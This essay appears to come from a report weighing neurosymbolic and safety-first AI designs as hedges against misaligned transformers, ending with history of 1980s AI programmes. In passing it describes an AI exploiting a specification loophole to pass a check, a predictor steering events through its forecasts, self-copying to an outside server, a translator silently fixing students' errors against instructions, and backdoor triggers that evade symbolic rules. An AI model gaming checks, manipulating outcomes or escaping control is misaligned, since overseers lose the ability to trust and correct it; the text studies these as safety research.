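State-space, diffusion and JEPA models still rely mostly on a neural network. A neurosymbolic system combines a trained network with symbols and rules that people can read, and a conventional program applies the rules exactly. This is a bigger departure from the transformer than a new kind of layer. The US defence research agency DARPA funds such systems through its ANSR programme. Whether they are a better hedge depends on how many failures come from the work that the rules take over.

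### From an image to an answer

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) describes a simple neurosymbolic system called VLC. One of its tasks is to add two handwritten numbers in a picture. A vision-language model, a network that takes in images as well as text, reads the digits and outputs, for example, "640, 280". Ordinary software converts the numbers to binary, 1010000000 and 0100011000. A logical circuit, compiled beforehand from the rules of addition, adds them to get 1110011000, and the software converts the result back to 920.

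The circuit always adds correctly. For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models to give the answer directly. These models did well on pictures with as many objects as the training pictures but failed on pictures with more, even though the rule was the same. VLC was consistently more accurate on the pictures with more objects.

But the circuit adds whatever numbers it receives. If the network misreads 640 as 540, the answer is 820 instead of 920, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. A network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will misread at least one of the six digits about 6% of the time, and the circuit can't correct those errors.

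### Where the network sits

In VLC, the network perceives and the rules decide. Some designs also pass the network's uncertainty on to the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The probability that the car must stop is then 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92. In general, the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* is

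*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum runs over every combination of symbols *c* from which the rules derive *y*. An answer that conflicts with the rules gets a probability of zero. The price is computation, because 21 yes-or-no symbols already have about two million combinations, although software can often exploit regularities in the rules to shorten the sum.

Some systems apply rules only during training. Semantic loss, one such method, penalises the network for giving probability to symbols that conflict with the rules or with the correct answer. The trained network then runs without the rules. This takes less computation, but nothing prevents the network from breaking a rule on an unfamiliar input, so for safety purposes it is still an ordinary neural network.

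Alternatively, a symbolic program can check what the network produces. A language model might write a plan, a computer program or a mathematical proof, which the checker then accepts or rejects. If the checker's rules cover everything that matters, the model's mistakes waste time but don't cause harm.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

When the network handles perception, developers often train it only on final answers because labelling every symbol is expensive. The network can then learn reasoning shortcuts, in which it assigns the wrong symbols to its inputs but the rules still produce the right answer.

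Suppose a system has to learn to recognize handwritten digits from two sums: a picture of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and a picture of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. It has the rules of addition built in but no labels for the individual digits. Marconato and colleagues give one shortcut that fits both sums, in which the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

| Digits in the picture | Correct answer | What the network reads | System's answer |
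|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (training) | 9 | 3 and 6 | 9 |
| 3 and 2 (training) | 5 | 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 5 and 3 (new) | 8 | 6 and 1 | 7 |
| 4 and 2 (new) | 6 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 5 and 5 (new) | 10 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

There are many more shortcuts. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it reads the 5 as whatever brings the total to 9, which gives ten possibilities. The 3 and the 2, which must total 5, have six. So sixty assignments fit the training data perfectly, and only one is correct. Adding the sum 5 + 5 = 10 to the training data fixes the 5, and with it the 4, which leaves six assignments. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 as well leaves only the correct one.

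Another remedy is to train the system on a second task that uses the same symbols. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving it the products of the two original pairs, 20 and 6, along with the sums. This cuts the sixty assignments to four. They say that only the intended assignment survives, but the network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because the order of the digits doesn't affect a sum or a product.

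For some rules, no amount of data is enough to ensure that a network reads its inputs correctly. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will always give the right answer, even if its training covered every possible pair. Similarly, under the driving rule, a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop the car for both. But if engineers reused that network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians.

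Like the agent in the maze that learned to go to green things, the network has learned something that fits its training but isn't what the designers intended. The rules narrow the possibilities but don't remove the problem, and they can make it harder to notice, since people tend to assume that a symbol named "pedestrian" detects pedestrians.

Experiments show that networks learn these shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained systems to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. A system trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, measured by F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications.

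Another test used real driving scenes, where a system had to choose actions using 21 symbols such as "road clear". It scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the symbols. Labelling the symbols during training raised the symbol score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a developer judged only on the actions would have no reason to pay for the labels.

### Fixing what the symbols mean

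Newer methods need far fewer labels. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave their system one labelled image of each digit. During training, the system uses only combinations of digits that fit the known answer, and gives more weight to those whose labelled images look most like the images being read. On the same 16-pair addition task, it identified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method without labelled images. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 32% to 99%.

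Handwritten digits suit this method because most 4s look alike. But a pedestrian may be a child behind a parked car or an adult carrying a ladder, and one picture can't represent both. The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists four kinds of remedy that researchers had tested on the driving task, including labelled symbols and labelled examples, and none had removed every shortcut.

Researchers can sometimes identify the risk of reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of red lights and pedestrians, and offers a procedure for checking whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. How designers connect the rules to the network also matters. Takemura and Inoue (2026) found this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate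 Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* when they encoded rules and constraints together in a single matrix.

A method called bears trains five to ten networks to get the right answers while encouraging them to learn different symbols. If the networks disagree about pedestrians but agree about green lights, the training data has fixed the meaning of "green light" but not of "pedestrian". Their disagreement doesn't remove the shortcut, but it shows people which symbols not to trust.

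The simplest remedy may be to take the symbols, as VLC does, from a large model that has already learned them from captioned images. Marconato and colleagues expect such pre-training to prevent some shortcuts, although they cite evidence that these models misidentify some basic visual concepts. This remedy has a drawback for a hedge, because the alternative system would then depend on a mainstream model for its perception.

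### Attacks on the network and proofs about the pipeline

A neurosymbolic system can also get its symbols wrong because someone has tampered with the network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the network gives a chosen response whenever an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tested neurosymbolic models on four reasoning tasks. The networks still learned the trigger, but the symbolic layer blocked the attack when the attacker's target was incompatible with the rules. In digit addition, for instance, an attacker could not make the system answer 19, since no two digits add up to it. But an attacker who knows the rules can choose a target they allow, such as a false answer of 18.

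Rules may be more useful for comparing several sources of information. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) reports early case studies in which combining sensor data with symbolic reasoning helped detect attacks on the sensors. For example, if a camera shows a car ahead but the radar gets no echo, a rule can flag the conflict even though neither reading looks suspicious by itself.

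Testing can't cover every attack, so some researchers try to prove that small ones will fail. The usual goal, as *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains, is to show that small changes to an input never change the network's output. For a network *f* and an input *x*₀, this means proving that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest change considered. There are usually infinitely many such inputs, so the verifier has to reason about all of them at once.

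In a neurosymbolic system, the proof has to cover the rules as well as the network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) does this by combining bounds on the network's behaviour with a compiled form of the logic. In the driving example, suppose no permitted change to the image can push the probability of a red light below 0.5 or that of a pedestrian below 0.1. The probability of having to stop then can't fall below 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If the car stops whenever this probability exceeds one half, no permitted change to the image can keep it moving.

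This guarantee is real, but it covers only small changes to particular images, and one of the experiments used networks with only four convolutional and two linear layers, far smaller than a modern vision-language model. It also doesn't show that the symbols are right. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light could pass, because the car would stop anyway. If engineers use the network's pedestrian label to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, a reasoning shortcut means they have proved only that it stops for whatever the network labels a pedestrian.

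### Proofs that a small program can check

Neurosymbolic methods are most convincing in mathematics, where the system doesn't have to interpret images. A language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so the kernel would reject a false step even if the model had made something up or was trying to deceive its users.

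This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The model can become larger and more capable while the kernel, the part people have to trust, stays the same. The kernel might contain a bug, but a small program is easier to inspect than a neural network, and other programmers could write a second kernel to check the first one's results.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, but the specification may not describe what they want. For example, if it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. A model rewarded for passing the check could exploit this loophole and still produce a valid proof. Specifications for AI that acts in the physical world are even harder to write because they also need a model of that world.

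### Errors in translation

Somebody also has to translate the specification or theorem from ordinary language, and developers increasingly use a language model for this. Lean can't check the translation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into a statement about prime numbers. Lean would accept the statement and, because it is true, a correct proof of it.

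Other mistakes are less obvious. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In a second example from the same paper, the set is empty because no number has the required property, so the code uses 0 without warning where a mathematician would see that the definition had failed. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, attributes 103 (35%) of its recorded errors to subtleties in how Lean represents types and operations. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

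*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of a standard theorem, which says that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, has a maximum. One version is correct. Another leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Attempts to prove it will therefore fail, which may lead somebody to the mistake.

The remaining version reverses the order of two phrases. The theorem is that there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. In the mistranslation, for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. A model could prove this in one line, and Lean would accept the proof. A system that keeps revising its translation until it finds a proof is therefore likely to keep errors that make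 a theorem easier to prove.

In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. If a specification contained ten statements of that difficulty and the errors were independent, the system would translate all ten faithfully only about 12% of the time.

Translation can also hide the mistakes that a checker is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that helps students check their proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One reason was that the translations of some incorrect steps did not compile. The software revised them until they did, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

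Some errors are already present in the mathematics being formalized. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize a large body of algebra in Lean, found that published mathematics contains mistakes, leaves conventions unstated and uses the same term for different objects. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) separates errors in interpreting a problem from errors in translating a correct interpretation into Lean. Better knowledge of Lean would fix only the second kind.

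People can compare the final statement with what they meant, which is much less work than checking a hundred-page proof, though they also have to check the definitions it uses. Developers are trying to automate this step too. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to score whether a Lean statement preserves the meaning of the original. If that model resembles the translator, both may misread a sentence in the same way, which is again the problem of correlated judges.

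### What the rules block and what they let through

| Failure | Effect of the symbolic part |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from correct symbols | Blocks it, if the rules apply while the system is running |
| An output that breaks a stated rule | Blocks it, if the symbols are correct |
| Misread or manipulated input | Inherits it, except where the result conflicts with a rule |
| Unwanted aims in a network that proposes actions | Inherits them, but limits the network to actions the checker accepts |
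| Symbols with the wrong meaning | Adds a false explanation that people may trust |
| Gaps or mistakes in the rules or specification | Adds them |
| Mistranslation from ordinary language | Adds it |

How well a neurosymbolic system works as a hedge depends on how the mainstream system's failures divide between these rows. Suppose a mainstream model fails on 10% of cases, 8% because it misreads the input and 2% because it reasons badly. A neurosymbolic system that used the same model for perception, and made no mistakes of its own, would fail only on the 8% that the model misreads. The two systems would therefore fail together on 8% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the pair of similar systems in the earlier example. If misreading instead caused failures on 2% of cases and bad reasoning on 8%, they would fail together on only 2%.

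A funder could pay for a separate perception network, but training it only on final answers would risk reasoning shortcuts, and labelling the symbols would cost more. Proof checking avoids this choice because the kernel doesn't need a perception network. The kernel also isn't trained and applies the same rules to every model, so, unlike a state-space layer, it stays distinct when mainstream developers adopt it. Proof checking is therefore more useful as a check on transformers than as a replacement for them, and only for work in which people can state exactly what they want.

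## Designs meant to be safe from the start

A proof checker can reject a false proof no matter what the system that wrote it was trying to do, but most of what people want from AI isn't a proof. Three proposals aim for similar protection in more general systems. LawZero's Scientist AI changes what a network learns to do, guaranteed safe AI adds a checker for actions in the outside world, and Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation divides the work into steps that people can follow. The people behind these designs give safety as their main reason, unlike most developers of state-space models.

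### A predictor that explains people instead of imitating them

LawZero is a non-profit in Montréal whose scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, was the lead author of the International AI Safety Report. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces unwanted goals in AI models to how they are usually trained. Pre-training teaches models to imitate text by people, who have drives of their own, and post-training rewards answers that users approve of. The core of LawZero's Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true, rather than imitating human text or aiming for users' approval.

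*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) begins with the training data. Software labels each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, in the form "someone claimed X", with its source and date. One example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The claim is false, but the record is true because the society did make the claim.

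The predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. Another component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for a claim, and one of them must always be that the claim is true. Suppose 90% of web pages about a herbal pill say that it cures colds, and all of those come from sellers who would say so whether or not it worked. A model trained on next-token prediction does best by repeating the claim 90% of the time. For the Scientist AI, the sellers' pages are no evidence either way, so a pill that had a 5% chance of working still has a 5% chance. A clinical trial is different. If a finding of no benefit has a probability of 0.9 when the pill is useless and 0.2 when it works, that finding lowers the chance that the pill works to

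(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1%.

The predictor is trained to give the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the whole data set. If *P*₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and *D* is the labelled data, the target for a statement *y* in context *x* is the posterior *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*). The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. The posterior can be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects those answers would have.

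### Consequence invariance

Rewarding accuracy isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because a forecast can change the event it is about. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the predictor forecasts 5%, but a forecast of 99% would start a run and make failure 99% likely. Both forecasts are accurate. A developer who compared two versions of the predictor by their errors after release would prefer the one that forecasts 99%, even without wanting the bank to fail, because the less likely outcome would happen only 1% of the time instead of 5%.

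LawZero's design forbids this kind of selection. The data set stays fixed during training, and training may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own. If several forecasts would come true once released, as with 5% and 99%, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people can audit.

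Bengio and colleagues define this property, consequence invariance, by imagining a shuffle *σ* that rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. For a predictor *Q*, let *σQ* be the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer the shuffled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

*ν*(*σQ*ₜ | *σQ*ₜ₋₁) = *ν*(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁),

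where *ν* gives the probability that one training step turns the predictor *Q*ₜ₋₁ into *Q*ₜ. Training would then run in the same way if the futures changed places, so it can't favour one of them for being more desirable.

A predictor is itself invariant if *σQ* = *Q*. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting "up" whenever the number was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above 5. Swapping up and down turns this into a predictor that steers to −5, so the original isn't invariant. A predictor that holds the number at zero can still be invariant, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is invariant, but a half-trained predictor probably won't be, so they require invariance only of the training. They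 admit that even this would be hard for outsiders to test.

### The safety bound

Real training never quite reaches the posterior, so the main result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Designers first name a harmful event *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate the risk of *H* if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a set amount or more. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7. A predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, its answers over a whole deployment raise the log-odds of *H* beyond a separate limit. To do that, it generally has to underestimate the risk repeatedly.

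The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*.

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training loss. *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any group. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most *C* · *R*, so the overall chance of a dangerous predictor, which is an average over the groups, is also at most *C* · *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a billion.

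The difficulty is showing that *C* and *R* are small, since Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

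The independence of errors is as doubtful here as it was for separately written programs. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one fault, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could cause most of the 10,000 errors. If one in a thousand predictors with similar loss had that fault, *R* would be at least one in a thousand. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument for rarity can fail if the harmful errors correspond to changes that barely affect the training loss.

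Bengio and colleagues make a stronger case for a small *C*. Training gives no signal in favour of dangerous predictors, so only an accidental correlation could favour them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, can directly reward a harmful strategy that scores well. A learned optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described might still emerge without such a signal. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would need the same coordinated pattern of errors as any other dangerous predictor, so the argument again depends on *R*. They also concede that a network could contain knowledge that never appears in its stated explanations.

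The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer events. The posterior itself must also be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, because many small risks, each acceptable alone, could add up. The paper offers a weaker result for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be.

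The theorem by Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes that follow no coordinated pattern, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They also leave hostile prompts and groups of interacting predictors to later work, so the theorem gives no support for using one Scientist AI to check another. LawZero plans to have a generator produce creative ideas and a neutral estimator judge them, but the theorem's bound covers only the predictor.

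The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. It sets requirements for the labelling software without giving an algorithm, and it proposes tests for others to run. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that *R* is small, but a search that found none would not prove the claim.

### Guarantees about what an action will do

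*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI against a world model, which describes mathematically what would follow from each action, and a specification of which results are acceptable. David Dalrymple was then at ARIA, a British government research agency, and Bengio was one of his co-authors. A verifier has to show that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the strictest version, no action reaches the outside world without a proof. The design makes no assumption about how the AI itself works.

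Let *π* be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, designers can use a set *M* of possible world models. A typical guarantee then has the form

P(*π* breaks the specification in *m*) ≤ *δ* for every *m* in *M*.

A complete proof of safety is the case where *δ* is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the true bound with more computation, so "guaranteed" doesn't always mean "proved". They rank verification methods from level 0 to level 10 and place ordinary tests near the bottom. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered.

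One of their examples is translating code from the language C into Rust. A language model writes the translation. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security weaknesses. The world model covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Programming languages have exact rules, so most of this can be stated precisely.

Another example is an AI that checks whether a DNA sequence is safe to make. It would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and nobody has a complete one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't contain.

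### When the model is wrong

A proof about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

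(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the risk *ε* is 0.1% per step, the chance of completing 10 steps safely is 99%, but the chance for 1,000 steps is only 37%. One suggestion is to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again. This helps only if people correct the model between approvals, because 100 approvals of 10 steps carry the same total risk as one approval of 1,000 steps. Somebody also has to estimate *ε*, and the estimate will leave out any hazard that nobody has thought of.

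They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI with a harmful plan needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while the verifier needs a model that covers every route. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to read. Their more persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes them explicit. Regulators could then challenge those assumptions, which is hard to do when they are implicit in a company's choice of tests.

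People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. That could work for a robot arm, if designers assume that a person nearby might step in any direction at up to running speed. It works less well for a chatbot, because hardly any message is provably safe if readers might do anything after reading it. If designers rule out some reactions, the proof depends on whether they ruled out the right ones.

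The specification has a similar gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Designers would still have to choose the default and put a value on every outcome.

Narrower guarantees look more achievable. Examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These would protect against a misaligned AI from any developer. Dalrymple and colleagues think such guarantees may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions of their plan are not.

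### Reasoning in steps that people can follow

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The aim is to copy the logical steps of human thought, not the neurons of the brain. Conjecture calls any computation that works without anybody knowing why "Magic", and wants designers to use as little of it as possible and track where they use it.

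For example, a system for paying invoices might have separate parts that read the invoice, find the matching order, compare the amounts and approve the payment. If it paid the wrong sum, an engineer could see which part had failed. A single large model might do the whole job better, but it would be harder to tell why it made a payment or what else it could do.

Conjecture claims that this understanding would let developers keep a system's abilities within a roughly human range, which existing laws and institutions already deal with. Conjecture's test is whether such systems could replace the people in any organisation without much changing how it behaves. This test is demanding because software can run faster than people and in many copies. A thousand copies of a human-level system working day and night could do things that no human organisation can, even if engineers understood every part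 of the system.

The 2023 statement contains no detailed design, experiment or proof. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it thought other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* is a little more specific. It recommends that developers train language models for specific, predictable tasks and build AI "by component, using LLMs sparingly". In December 2024 the company published a roadmap for what it calls cognitive software.

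Conjecture concedes that its path to advanced AI is slower. It likens its approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that needed a lot of hand-built knowledge, and the mainstream approach to AlphaZero, which is simpler and much stronger. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* adds that if the design worked, other developers would probably copy it and might not keep its safety properties.

When *Cognitive Emulation* appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about its isolation from other research. One thought the work would have almost no impact unless Conjecture was extraordinarily successful, because other safety researchers couldn't use its parts. Another, whose reasoning is closer to the case for funding a hedge, thought a really different approach was valuable because nobody yet knew how to align AI.

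### What each design replaces

| Design | What it changes | Where a transformer could sit | Shared failures it could avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Objective, data labels and surrounding software | In the predictor | Imitated human drives, flattery and exploitation of rewards |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Surrounding system | In the AI that proposes actions, and in tools that write models and proofs | Harmful actions that the world model and specification cover |
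| Cognitive Emulation | How the system divides up its work | In individual components | Unexpected abilities and plans that span many steps |

None of the designs requires a new kind of neural network. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI could in principle keep the predictive power of a language model while using the same architectures, data and computing power. A funder who looked only for non-transformers would therefore overlook this design, even though it changes the rewards and objectives that probably cause the most worrying failures.

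Suppose that in the earlier example, 15 points of the mainstream paradigm's 20% chance of failing badly come from imitation and rewards, and 5 come from hazards that the common data don't reveal. A state-space model with the usual training could share all 20 points. A Scientist AI that worked as intended would share only the 5, though it might also have faults of its own.

Shortcuts could undo this advantage. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor should not start from a pre-trained language model, except in experiments that compare the two approaches. A company in a hurry might start from one anyway, and the predictor could then inherit the imitative behaviour that the design is meant to avoid. The predictor could also inherit faults from the labelling software. If a mainstream model did the labelling and wrongly labelled a popular claim as an established fact, the predictor would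 learn it as fact.

Guaranteed safe AI has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write parts of the world model and translate specifications into formal language. If the model that wrote the world model resembled the one proposing actions, both might miss the same hazard, and the verifier would then approve a harmful action with a valid proof. Using models from separate developers, or having human experts audit the world model, would reduce that risk. In Cognitive Emulation, a fault inside a language-model component would remain, but it would affect fewer steps and be easier to trace.

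Both the Scientist AI's guardrail and the guaranteed-safe verifier also need people to define harm. If they used the same definition, both would let through any harm it left out. A funder who supported both could ask separate teams to write the definitions. The teams might still miss some of the same harms, as separate teams of programmers made the same mistakes in geometry.

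## Earlier government bets on an AI paradigm

In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each funded a large national programme to develop next-generation computing. All three programmes relied heavily on the kind of AI that most researchers then favoured. Neural networks, a minority approach that later became dominant, received far less funding. The programmes show what can go wrong when a state backs a paradigm and how hard it is to know afterwards which funder deserves credit, although none of them was intended as insurance against misalignment.

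The favoured kind of AI depended on knowledge that people wrote down. An expert system applies if-then rules collected from specialists, such as "if the engine is hot and the coolant is low, suspect a leak". In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is Cara's father, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can conclude that Ann is Cara's grandparent without a written procedure for finding grandparents.

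### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and private companies set up an institute called ICOT to design computers around logic programming. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) over ten years and the staff at around 100 young engineers, many of them on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers. An encyclopaedia entry, *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives a total of just under ¥57 billion by 1994.

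ICOT regarded logical inference from stores of knowledge as the core of future computing, and combined it with parallel processing. If a hundred rules might answer a question, a hundred processors could each try one. Its engineers designed special machines and languages for this. By 1992, ICOT had a complete prototype that brought together ten years of research.

The special machines were the main weakness. A machine that starts out ten times as fast as a general-purpose computer of the same price loses that advantage in five years if general-purpose computers double in speed every 18 months. To keep the same lead, its makers would need a successor ten times as fast by then, with far fewer customers to pay for it. Ordinary workstations caught up with ICOT's machines in this way.

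Parallel processing also forced a compromise in the language. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. ICOT's parallel language committed to a rule once certain opening conditions held, and did not go back to try others. This made the processors easier to coordinate, but programmers had to write much of the search themselves, which logic programming was supposed to spare them.

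The evaluators disagreed mainly about what the project was for. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the speed it gained from parallelism. Some evaluators had spent time at ICOT, including Evan Tick, who visited in 1987 and returned on a year-long grant (Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*). Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, acknowledge widespread criticism that nothing commercial came of the project, but reply that MITI's goal was basic research for the international community. That is a fair defence of the research, but the project would still have failed as a hedge, because it produced a working alternative that few users had any reason to adopt.

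### The US Strategic Computing Initiative

The American programme was partly a reply to the Japanese one. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that many in Congress found the Fifth Generation more alarming than the Soviet Union. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the initiative between 1983 and 1993. The book is the most thorough account of the initiative and is unusually independent. DARPA commissioned it but withdrew funding after arguing with the historians over control of the findings.

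DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and see which uses became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on naming products that the armed forces would want, and chose a robot vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and battle-planning software for the navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in selling the programme to his willingness to make such promises. Kahn thought making them was foolish because research is so uncertain.

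The products depended on expert systems, and DARPA paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose "shells" for them. A shell contains the software for reasoning but no knowledge of any subject, so customers can add rules for their own. DARPA hoped for systems of 30,000 rules, running at 12,000 rules a second. Neither company produced the general shell. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's research, gave a goal of 10,000 rules or more in a 1987 article. The 1992 version made no prediction about speed.

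Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems succeeded when programmers narrowed a problem and wrote clever software for that problem alone. If he was right, the systems shared no principle of reasoning that could be built into a shell. The military projects had to fall back on software written for each task.

Reliance on LISP, the usual language of American AI, caused further trouble. DARPA bought researchers special LISP machines just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations. Teknowledge had also written its shell in LISP, but General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted software in the more common language C. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating the shell.

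Some parts of the programme did well. By its end, researchers had systems that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as the 1983 plan had promised. DARPA had abandoned speech recognition in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. The new systems relied heavily on statistics about sounds and word order, so one of the clearest successes of a programme known for expert systems came largely from a different approach. The navy got two useful planning systems. People credited logistics software called DART with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI, a claim that Roland and Shiman report without checking. DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

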